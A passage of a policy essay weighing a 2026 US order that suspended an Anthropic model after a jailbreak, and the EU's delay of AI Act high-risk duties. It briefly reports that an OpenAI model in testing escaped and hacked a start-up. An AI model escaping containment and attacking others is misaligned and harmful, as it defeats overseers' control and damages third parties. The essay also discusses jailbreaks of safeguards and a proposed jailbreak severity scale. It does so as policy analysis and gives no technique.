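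The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the most successful prediction. When President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing of advanced models, the paper argued that this would amount to compulsory approval in practice. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had permitted a full release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the political left.

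### Was the order reasonable on 12 June?

The best case for the order is that a government can lift a suspension within weeks, but nobody can take back a hacking technique once a hostile state has learned it. Suppose the suspension did 1 unit of harm and a serious attack would do 500. Suspending the models would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. Officials who had just heard of a "cyber weapon" from a company they trusted might well have believed it would cut the chance by that much.

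But the calculation depends on how much the order reduced the risk. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could have got the same help from other models. One of the models that passed Anthropic's test, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so Chinese military intelligence hardly needed an American model for this. The order seems to have barely reduced the risk from Amazon's technique.

It is fair to hold this against officials only if they could have learned it at the time. They could have, by trying the same requests on models already on sale, and Anthropic was telling them what they would find. They also had milder options, such as setting a deadline for a fix. The order against all foreign nationals shut out some of Anthropic's own researchers, whom Rozenshtein thinks the company might have needed to repair the fault.

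A defender of the order could answer that Amazon's technique was a warning sign. If someone had found one way past the safeguards within three days of the release, others might soon find worse ones. I think this is the most reasonable argument for the order, but it is weakened by the earlier testing. The testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities and hadn't found one. Anthropic had also said when it released Fable 5 that people would find narrow jailbreaks.

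On the public evidence, the order does badly by the foresight standard. The government may have had secret evidence that would change this judgment, but if its real motive was to punish the company, no evidence about hacking would excuse the order.

Later events can easily mislead people about whether the government was right to be nervous in June. In July an OpenAI model that was still in testing escaped and hacked a start-up, which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes as a "wake-up call". Two members of Congress, one from each party, responded with a bill to create an AI kill switch. But the July model belonged to another company and escaped from a test, so the incident is very weak evidence of whether a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 justified a worldwide shutdown.

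### What Washington learned

The learning standard is kinder to the order. In less than three weeks, the people involved found out what the jailbreak could do, fixed it and lifted the restriction, which is much faster than most regulators correct anything. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also started work on a common scale for jailbreaks. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it

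- gives people abilities they couldn't get from existing tools
- works for many kinds of attack
- takes little effort to turn into a real attack
- is easy for others to find.

Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first of these, so officials with such a scale in June might have asked the right question before sending the letter.

The companies are doing most of that learning in public, but the government is not. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June order as arbitrary because it followed no agreed thresholds. Officials have since finished a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but they have kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) complained about the secrecy in August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and Conner (2026) was still asking in October, in *The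 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials who heard of a similar jailbreak today would check what weaker models can do before acting.

The episode may also have discouraged people from sharing evidence. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to the shutdown of Anthropic's best product. The next company that finds a minor flaw in a partner's model may prefer not to tell the government.

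The visible results are mostly bad. The order closed one narrow loophole, but customers lost the models for 19 days and programmers now get more false alarms. The larger effects have yet to appear. Froman predicts that foreign customers will hesitate to rely on American models that Washington can switch off, and that some will choose weaker ones, largely Chinese. If many do, the order will have done great harm. That harm could still prove small by comparison if the order made other companies strengthen their safeguards before a release and so prevented a serious attack.

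### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

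When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess systems. It also said there were no harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell a company what it has to do to comply. The Commission warned that going ahead anyway could make compliance much more expensive. According to 150sec, companies had been saying that they couldn't comply without clearer standards. In the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, lawmakers describe the change as a kind of learning, in which experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the rest.

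Sun accepts that the delay may be a sensible response to the bottlenecks, but warns that it could leave people less protected just as AI spreads, and that "adaptation" could become a euphemism for retreat or for industry getting its way. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) predicted that a law meant to simplify things might complicate them, because nobody would know when the duties began. The final law fixed the dates, but by then companies had spent eight months preparing for a deadline that might move.

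Only four months have passed since then, and the people most likely to suffer from the delay will be hard to find. An applicant rejected by a faulty program in 2027 may never learn that a program was involved. Nobody can apply the results standard until some time after the duties begin, and even then it will require estimating what would have happened if the duties had begun on time.

The delay was defensible by the foresight standard. Without the technical standards, every company would have had to guess what the law required, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most. But the EU had other options. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late, and lawmakers could have postponed only the duties that depended on the missing standards. The timetable they chose in 2024 may deserve more criticism than the delay. If such standards are often late,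 lawmakers should have known the timetable was too optimistic, because they could have looked up the record.

### Learning or retreat?

A regime might postpone a rule because it is learning or because it is giving in to lobbying, so the delay alone can't show which is true of the EU. The details of the law contain evidence for both explanations.

The Commission's first proposal would have tied the start of the duties to evidence that the necessary tools were ready. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that once the Commission decided they were, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems within six months and to AI in products within a year. If the tools had been ready in January 2027, job applicants could have been protected by July. Under the final law, they will wait until December even if the tools are ready sooner. But companies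 help write the standards, and a fixed date gives them less reason to delay the work.

The treatment of machinery is more suspicious. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which is not a strong source, reports that lawmakers exempted machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime after lobbying by the German chancellor. Late standards can't explain a permanent exemption. But the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery rules, so the protection may only be moving from one law to another.

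Other parts of the amendment make the law stricter. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it adds two bans and gives the AI Office new enforcement powers, which suggests that the government isn't giving up on regulating AI. The National Law Review advises companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

Better evidence will arrive over the next two years:

| What to watch | If the EU is learning | If the EU is retreating |
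|---|---|---|
| Standards and national authorities | Ready well before December 2027 | Still missing, and nobody is in a hurry |
| Complaints about high-risk systems during the delay | Officials collect them and use them to improve the rules | Officials ignore them |
| Requirements for machinery | As strict as the AI Act's, and in force by August 2028 | Weaker or late |
| December 2027 | The duties start | Lawmakers postpone them again although the standards are ready |

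The last row would probably be the most informative. Suppose someone now thinks learning and retreat are equally likely explanations. Suppose they also think that, if the standards are ready, a retreating EU would have a 60% chance of postponing the duties again and a learning EU a 10% chance. With the standards ready, a second postponement would then raise the probability of retreat from 50% to 86%, while a start on time would lower it to 31%. If the standards were still missing, another delay would be harder to interpret, though a second failure for the same reason would be some evidence against learning.

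### The verdicts so far

| Decision | Results standard | Foresight standard | Learning standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Cannot yet be given | Sound on labelling, lucky in their timing | Quick to revise, but it is unclear how officials find mistakes |
| American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cannot yet be given | Poor, unless secret evidence supports it | Quick to reverse, but the rules that followed are secret |
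| EU's postponement of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Cannot yet be given | Defensible, though narrower options existed | Cannot yet be given |
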